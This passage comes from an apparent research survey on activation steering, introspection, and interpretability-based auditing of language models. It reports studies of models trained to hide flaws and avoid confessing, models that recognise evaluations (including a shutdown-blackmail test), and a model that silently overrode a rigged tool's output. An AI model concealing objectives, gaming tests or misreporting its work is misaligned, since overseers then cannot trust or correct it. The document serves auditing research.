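| Tokens written | Rerunning the model for each layer | Saving activations in one pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 166 s | 4 s | 41.5× |
| 300 | 498 s | 15 s | 33.2× |
| 500 | 833 s | 20 s | 41.7× |

This model has 32 layers, so the repeated passes alone would account for most of the difference. The timings don't include the same model running without instruments, so they don't show how much the reading slows it down. With every layer recorded, the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 2,500 tokens in 125 seconds, or about 20 tokens a second.

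The paper's measurements need to be carefully repeated before anyone relies on its exact figures. Desai and colleagues give both 75 and 61.3 seconds for the same 1,500-token run, and one caption still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results. They also report that steering Llama 3.1 8B worked at layer 35 and hardly at all at layer 62, but the model has neither layer. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they found the strongest effect at layer 35 of 80, in a test that measured only the model's choice between answers A and B.

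The design is simple, and a production probe needs only part of what it provides. A probe can take its dot product as soon as the layer has run, then discard the activation and keep one number per token. For 1,500 tokens, that is about 3 kilobytes instead of nearly 2 gigabytes. A lens or a verbalizer needs the whole vector, so a developer who wants to use one later to investigate flagged conversations must either store activations for all of them or run the model again on the saved text.

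## How model size affects steering and reading

Most of the steering experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and commercial models are probably much larger. Whether the results carry over depends on how steering and reading change with size, and the published trends conflict.

### Opposite trends in Llama 2 and Pythia

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built refusal vectors from contrasting multiple-choice answers, added them at one layer at a time, and measured the change in how often the model chose the refusing answer. The largest change at any layer shrank as models grew. They fitted the curve

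$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so this one is no guide to models of other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it, but they didn't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the vectors were weaker relative to the larger models' activations, since the team set each vector's length by the average length of such vectors, not by the length of the activations it was added to. They suggest trying stronger vectors on larger models.

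Billa found a trend in the other direction in five Pythia models, using 23 concepts:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts predicted to be steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average measured change in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Rank correlation between prediction and measured effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

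The number of concepts predicted to be steerable rises with model size and then levels off. A concept is counted if its linear accessibility, the logit-lens score described earlier, exceeds 0.1 at some layer. The measured steering effect, however, did not rise steadily with size and was highest at 410 million parameters. The predictor worked much less well on the smallest model, so that model's count is harder to interpret.

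The ranking of concepts by steering effect carried over between models better than the size of the effect did. Accessibility scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a rank correlation of 0.85 with steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher could therefore use a small model to decide which concepts to try on a somewhat larger one.

### How the units can create a trend

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether such trends come from the models or from the measurements. They added mean-difference vectors for concepts such as Paris while the models read neutral prompts. Their main comparison used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

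A common but careless procedure made steerability seem to emerge in larger models. The team added each raw vector with the same multiplier at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the first target token, and the effect rose steadily with model size. As described earlier, the same multiplier gives each Qwen3 model a different relative push. The apparent rise disappeared when the team corrected any one of three things: the units of strength, the fixed layer and strength, or the first-token measure. The better measure was the log-probability of words about Paris minus that of words about a control concept, such as Tokyo.

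Normalising the strength with the formula given earlier is not enough if the layer and strength are still chosen arbitrarily. The table compares results from a hand-picked layer and strength with results from settings chosen on a separate set of concepts.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of concepts that passed, hand-picked setting | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
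| Share that passed, setting chosen on other concepts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Average effect, setting chosen on other concepts | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

To pass, a concept's vector had to favour that concept's words, the control concept's vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. The hand-picked setting makes steering appear to collapse in larger models. It used a layer two-thirds of the way through, whereas the better procedure chose a later layer for every model.

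For that procedure, Wu and colleagues divided 24 concepts into four groups. They chose the layer and strength that worked best on three groups, tested that setting on the fourth, and rotated which group was used for testing. The table's rows come from different sets of concepts, so only their overall patterns are comparable.

### Why the result shows neither growth nor constancy

Wu and colleagues then fitted a line to the effects from the better procedure:

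$$\text{effect} = a + b\,\log_2(\text{number of parameters})$$

The slope $b$ is the change in effect each time the model doubles in size. The estimate was +0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings, so the estimated slope would add 1.4 to the effect over the whole series, with an interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.3. The average effect was about 12, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of more than a quarter. Because the interval includes zero, the study could not detect a trend, but one may still exist. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

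The real uncertainty is even larger than this interval, which comes from resampling the concepts and leaves out chance differences between models. The five Qwen3 models are separate training runs, and the effect fell from 17.2 to 6.9 between two neighbouring sizes, far more than any trend in the series. A line fitted to the five averages alone has nearly the same slope, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3. When Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with half as many test prompts per concept, their own interval widened to between −2.87 and +4.05.

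Steering still worked on larger models, with a clearly positive effect in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The effect was much smaller in Llama at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion (4.5 against 11.0), but slightly larger in Gemma 2 at 27 billion than at 9 billion (22.9 against 21.0). The team tried fewer combinations of layer and strength on the largest models, so it may have missed the best settings for those models. It also ran them at reduced numerical precision, but this made little difference in a check on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

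Models of different sizes may also differ in how sensitive they are to equal edits. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that strong rotations of the activations raised prediction error more in a 70-billion-parameter model than in the smaller models it tested.

Another approach is to compare models at the same loss of capability. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose the steering strength that changed a behaviour most while keeping the estimated loss on each of three capability benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested the same setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Raj used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, partly to avoid large differences in size, so the results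 don't show how this trade-off changes as models grow.

None of this disproves the decline that Ali and colleagues measured, because Wu and colleagues steered towards concepts, and refusal may behave differently. Settling the question would require repeating the Llama 2 experiment with normalised strengths.

### Correcting course under steering

A larger model might also counteract steering while it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave each model 38 requests for explanations and steered it off topic by boosting an unrelated SAE feature at every token of the reply. They set the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked for replies in which the model openly started again, and scored each attempt.

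In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of replies, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered replies. This improvement rate was below 1% for Llama-3.1-8B and for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each figure comes from more than 4,500 replies. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 replies without steering. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors built from Wikipedia text instead of SAE features gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6%.

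Other controls separate the restart from what happens after it. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time. A model can therefore restart just because of the text already in its reply, without detecting that anyone changed its activations. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain this way. When the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening as long as its own corrected text, its replies improved only about half as much as they did after its own corrections, so the on-topic words explain only about half of the recovery.

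McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 SAE features that distinguished on-topic from off-topic replies. Setting them to zero cut successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not reduce the number of restarts. Instructing the model to stop and return to the topic raised successful corrections to 14.8%.

The researchers say they can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between models. Only one of the five models showed substantial resistance, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did not show intermediate resistance. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48–62% for the others, which left more layers to counteract the vector. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so a smaller model that returned to the subject without saying so would score zero.

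A 3.8% failure rate is low for a developer who relies on steering. But resistance could interfere with useful steering as well as attacks, because the model cannot distinguish between them.

### Asking a model whether someone has edited it

Whether a model can detect an edit to its activations is a separate question from whether it can correct the result. Anthropic described the best-known detection experiments in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025), and Lindsey gives the full account in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry".

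A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The standard models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made Claude more likely to answer yes, and found that they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

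Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, which suggests the ability might grow with scale. Among the other Claude models, however, success did not closely follow capability. Versions of the same model with different later training also gave very different results.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that how often a model reports injections can change greatly at a fixed size. In the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, removing the refusal direction raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Refusal training had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, so the lower detection rate understated what it could detect. The version without chat training claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

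The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B published a copy from each stage of training, and useful detection first appeared in the copy trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The same study found higher detection in Qwen3-235B than in Gemma 3 27B. But those models differ in training as well as size, and the Gemma result shows that training alone can change detection about sixfold.

A model can also show weaker signs of detection internally that don't appear in its answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examined the internal predictions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two larger models. In all three, the signal that an injection had occurred peaked before the final layers and then weakened.

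Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could report an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept. The models' wrong guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple".

*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether the models detect an edit. In the original design, every edit also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only unusualness would do just as well. The study added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any edit to its activations. Four open models often reported edits in these trials, even after the researchers had explained the difference. For open models, the evidence supports some ability to detect that something is unusual, but doesn't show that they monitor their own activations.

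### Training models to detect steering

Models detect injected vectors much more reliably when a developer trains them to do so. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts to report whether a vector had been injected and what it represented, then tested them on 121 new concepts. For five of the models, they also measured how often steering produced a chosen wrong answer to a factual question, averaged over six steering strengths.

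| Model | Detects an injection, before training | After training | Gives the chosen wrong answer, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
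| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

The trained models made no false reports when nothing was injected. The larger model did better within both the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, but Gemma 2 9B beat Llama 3 70B, so size doesn't predict which model does better across families. The researchers also used raw vectors, so the effective injection strength may have differed between models, the same problem Wu and colleagues found.

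Learning to detect steering did not help any of the five models resist it. After training, all of them more often gave the wrong answer that the steering vector pushed them toward. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the replies from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead.

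Fine-tuning also weakened other safeguards. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after. Fonseca Rivera and Africa think the model turns the injected vector into a signal for its report, but that this signal does nothing to cancel the vector's effect on other words.

The learned detector also worked on only a narrow range of vectors. It detected vectors built by other methods if they pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean-difference vectors used in training. It missed almost all vectors built from principal components, which pointed in other directions. An evaluator who steers a model during a safety test can't assume that the model won't detect the edit, but a model that detects one kind of vector may not detect another.

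### Reading small and large models

Simple reading methods can work across the whole range of open models that researchers have compared. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the model's activation at the city's name. On cities outside the training set, the probes explained roughly 43–68% of the variation in each of 17 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With shuffled coordinates, they explained almost none. The test doesn't involve choosing a steering strength or picking neurons by hand, so it avoids several possible sources of a false trend.

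Claims about individual neurons depended more on the selection method. When the team selected neurons whose activation had the strongest linear relation to a number's size, every selected neuron's activation rose or fell steadily as the number grew. A rule that allowed nonlinear relations also found neurons in every model whose activation peaked at a middle value. These were common among the best-tuned neurons in Llama and rare among those in Qwen. A researcher who used only the linear rule could have mistaken its effect for a fact about how models represent numbers.

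When a method needs training, the tool usually changes along with the model. SAEs need larger dictionaries to reach the same error on larger models, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same data, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The Opus NLA reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two throughout training but did best on four of five tests of what its explanations revealed.

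This could mean that larger models are easier to read, but the study can't show it. The researchers chose the settings and training budget separately for each model and say the three results are not a controlled comparison of scale. The Opus verbalizer is also a more capable language model, so it may write better explanations or make better guesses from the same amount of information. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. A fairer comparison would give each NLA a similar training budget and include a reader of the same capability that saw only the text.

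### Why latent-knowledge tests expire

The tests may stop working on a stronger model. Bazzani and Mossing designed their questions about blog authors, books and essay writers to test latent knowledge, which a model represents but fails to report when asked. They chose attributes that help to predict the next word but chatbot training probably doesn't teach a model to state. The tests suit Qwen3-8B because it reports these attributes badly when given only the document.

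These tests don't suit Claude Opus 4.8, which does much better from the document alone. An NLA for Opus could name the right period without revealing anything that Opus would not have said if asked, so a high score would no longer show that the NLA had found hidden knowledge. The blog author's age was the hardest attribute for Opus to infer. Predicting age may still leave room for improvement, or the text may contain little information about it.

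Before using such a test on another model, a researcher should ask the model about the attribute in many different wordings to check that it can't reliably answer correctly. If it can, Bazzani and Mossing recommend finding other attributes that should help with prediction but that the model reports badly. These get harder to find as models improve, because the researcher still needs to know the right answers.

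Tests based on the model's behaviour transfer more easily between models. The test with misleading marks works on any model that is sometimes misled by them. Another test gives the model a clerical task with a broken tool and checks whether explanations reveal that the model invented the result. This test needs a model that sometimes invents results without saying so.

### Which sizes outsiders can test

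People outside an AI company can read and edit activations only in models whose weights are public. Wu and colleagues ran models with up to 14 billion parameters on a single GPU, and used reduced precision for those with 24 to 72 billion. Researchers have also run injection tests on a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B, and Nanda's group built a Jacobian lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. These are single results, however, and the comparisons across many sizes stop at about 70 billion parameters.

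Outsiders can send prompts to closed models such as Claude, but they can't inject vectors into them. For this reason, *Can LLMs Introspect?* could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on the original model and tested open models instead. Anthropic also doesn't publish the parameter counts of its Claude models, so outsiders can't tell from its published comparisons how an effect changes with size.

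## Whether the readings help people who audit models

An auditor looks for harmful tendencies that a model hasn't shown in ordinary use. To test whether a reading method helps, researchers need a model whose hidden tendency they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know the flaw try to find it. Researchers can then compare how often the investigators succeed with and without the method.

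### The model with a secret about reward models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that knowingly exploits errors in reward models. Developers often use these models in reinforcement learning to score replies in place of human raters, and a model in training can learn to exploit errors in the scores.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the developers first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must discover that the model has learned that its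 odd habits exploit errors in reward models, not just notice a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes.

Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, but people can play the game only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to stick to its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers developed the agent on this game, so it may do worse on others.

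Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in these tests could win with an SAE trained on text that included the synthetic documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The successful SAE may therefore have been an indirect way of searching for incriminating documents.

### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text, then gave them to a new agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose that model because it had no information about the original game. The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained some information about the invented study even though the generic text never mentioned the study.

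According to Anthropic's announcement, agents without access to training data won 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

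| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Wins rose | No reliable gain |
| Only the first-stage text, which included the synthetic documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

Agents did better with only the first-stage text than with all the data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages because they expected the flaw to come from there. With the first-stage text alone, they searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. A simple search can therefore work better than an NLA if the auditor has the right documents.

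The advantage without training data matters because a real flaw may not come from any identifiable documents. But the result covers one target, and the researchers had useful prior knowledge about it. They read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual habits but never the connection to reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The auditor would also have to identify the few correct reports, given a success rate of 12–15%.

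### AuditBench and its 56 targets

*AuditBench* covers many more kinds of flaw. Its main targets are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and to others with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by only showing them good replies or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions.

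The training against confession was necessary. *AuditBench* reports that before this training, models taught from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models taught from conversations on about 9%. The training, which used KTO, cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. The table shows success rates for some of the tools. A "helper" is another model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results to the agent.

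| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Each of those three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the top three tools needs access to activations. Tools that do need it helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the target. On models taught from documents and given the milder training against confession, the five activation-based tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO-trained models, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering vector were the best of the five, while SAEs and the logit lens added little.

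Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had never been trained to commit, which led the agent to pursue false leads. This conflicts with the 2026 result described earlier, in which an honesty direction doubled the discovery rate on the same collection of models. The two teams built and applied their directions separately, so how a direction is built and applied probably matters a lot.

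A tool with a low average can still be useful for finding a particular behaviour. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific laws. On the version taught from documents with the milder training, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the helper-assisted tools raised this to 15. The SAE's active features included AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. None of the activation-based tools revealed another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the target write user messages, in some of which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

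### When an agent has the evidence and misses the answer

*AuditBench* also checked, without using an agent, whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often didn't use the tools they had. They never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. They also failed to see what useful evidence meant. One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The SAE found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

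A stronger agent might close part of the gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. The targets may also be unusually easy to read, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in activations. Success on these games therefore doesn't show that the tools work on behaviour that arises without deliberate training.

### Predicting behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had implanted. Their method, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users and investigates its cause by editing the prompt. It has four steps:

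1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a single reply.
3. An agent tests possible causes by editing the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target writes 30 new replies, and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
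4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only the well-supported cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, usually as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. A complete investigation cost about $1.90 in Claude fees.

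Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effect of each edit as the correct answer, rather than the agent's explanation, because an explanation can be convincing and still miss an important cause. A second agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points.

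The test includes only edits with clear results, which changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15. The difference between two rates measured on 30 replies each has a standard error of at most 13 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 50-point change. The edits that had little effect are hard to rule out by common sense, because the investigating agent had thought them worth trying. Further checks removed vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results that didn't repeat, leaving 1,294 predictions for Gemma.

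The predictor could make up to five calls to one of three tools. It could question an activation oracle about part of the conversation, get NLA descriptions of up to 32 tokens per call, or get the 15 strongest SAE features at each of up to 32 tokens. It couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table shows AUROC for three models in the role of predictor:

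| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the conversation alone, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result held with Qwen3-8B as the target and with a reasoning model. Changing the number of calls or tokens made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight. Supplying the NLA's description of every token in short conversations did not help either.

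### Why the tools gave no advantage

With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the tools changed its yes-or-no answer on 8–16% of predictions, mostly towards saying that the edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that had little effect but fell from 73% to 63% for edits that had a large one, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

One case shows how an NLA can mislead. A user asked what kinds of goals Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were about famous streamers, which made it plausible that Gemma had picked xqc for being famous. The predictor slightly favored the right answer when it had only the conversation, but switched to a wrong one after reading the explanations.

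In another case, the NLA helped. Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The predictor attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. Gemma made the same mistake when the agent showed it only that piece of code.

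Karvonen and colleagues looked for a general reason and found that the tools almost always described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The NLA explanations that the predictor requested stated a causal link for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Checking every token raised this share from 0.6% to 1.2%. Weaker hints were more common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already infer from the conversation, and adding them to its estimates raised AUROC by 0.001.

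The missing links help explain why the same kinds of tool do well on implanted behaviours. A model trained to hide a secret word may represent that word when nothing in the conversation suggests it, so an auditor can find it by looking for concepts that don't belong. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was in the prompt along with everything else Gemma was processing, so even an accurate list of concepts wouldn't show which one caused the mistake.

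Activations from a single layer may not contain this information, in which case auditors would need methods that trace computation across layers, such as attribution graphs. Or the activations may contain it, but current tools fail to extract it. The study can't distinguish these explanations because all three of its tools read activations and none was trained to answer causal questions of this kind.

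One objection to the test is that anyone with access to the model can make an edit and see its effect, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. Interpretability is most useful for questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that those questions have no known answers, so researchers have to check the tools on similar questions whose answers are known. Failing on the easier questions suggests that a tool will also fail on the harder ones, but how strongly depends on how similar the two kinds of question are.

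Defenders of NLAs also recommend using them to suggest explanations, not to choose between competing ones. To test this use, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which had finished training before the NLA paper appeared, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which could have made guessing easier. Still, the published cases are only weak evidence that an NLA suggests causes a strong language model would miss.

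The same data can train a model to predict its own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation. But a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B did as well as Qwen3-8B itself. Qwen3-8B therefore seems to have learned general patterns in its behaviour without using any special access to its own activations.

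### Measuring evaluation awareness before release

Developers also use these tools in pre-release audits, where nobody knows the right answer. One of their main concerns is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good test results don't predict how it will behave in use.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each test transcript and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being evaluated if a language model judged that at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to evaluation. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, one description included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate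 me", although Claude had written nothing like this.

By this measure, awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. The rate was below 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude.

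Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the measure in three ways:

- They compared evaluations with real use. Besides the low rate in ordinary conversations, only 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.
- They steered Opus towards or away from representing a test. On all six evaluations, the measured awareness rose or fell as expected.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

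The steering check is less convincing than it looks because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have been describing the added vector. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because the researchers didn't edit the activations directly. However, a prompt that looks less like a benchmark also gives the NLA fewer benchmark-like features to describe, whether or not the model treated those features as signs of a test.

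Fraser-Taliente and colleagues emphasise that the percentages also can't be read as the model's own estimate of whether it is being tested. They depend on the number of tokens sampled. With 50 tokens per transcript, wrongly flagging one description in 1,000 would cause about 5% of transcripts to be counted as aware by mistake. The percentages can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the measured rate of awareness was lower than the rate at which Claude openly expressed it, partly because 50 random tokens could easily miss the sentence in which Claude mentioned a test. The measure is suited to comparing evaluations or model versions under the same procedure.

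Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA is less prone to both problems because it reads an activation recorded during the original reply. A linear probe would have the same advantage.

### Faulty training data behind language switching

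The clearest practical success of an NLA involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before Claude wrote any Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

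They examined five transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the new language long before Claude switched to it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

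The faulty examples are evidence in themselves, so the discovery doesn't depend on trusting the NLA. This was also one of the cases whose cause Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude to guess. Opus 4.1 named the cause within three guesses every time and Opus 4.5 did so 6 times out of 10, so the NLA may have saved some effort without being essential.

In another audit, the team rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the team concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. That conclusion is less certain than the one about language switching, because nothing outside the model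 could confirm it.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview

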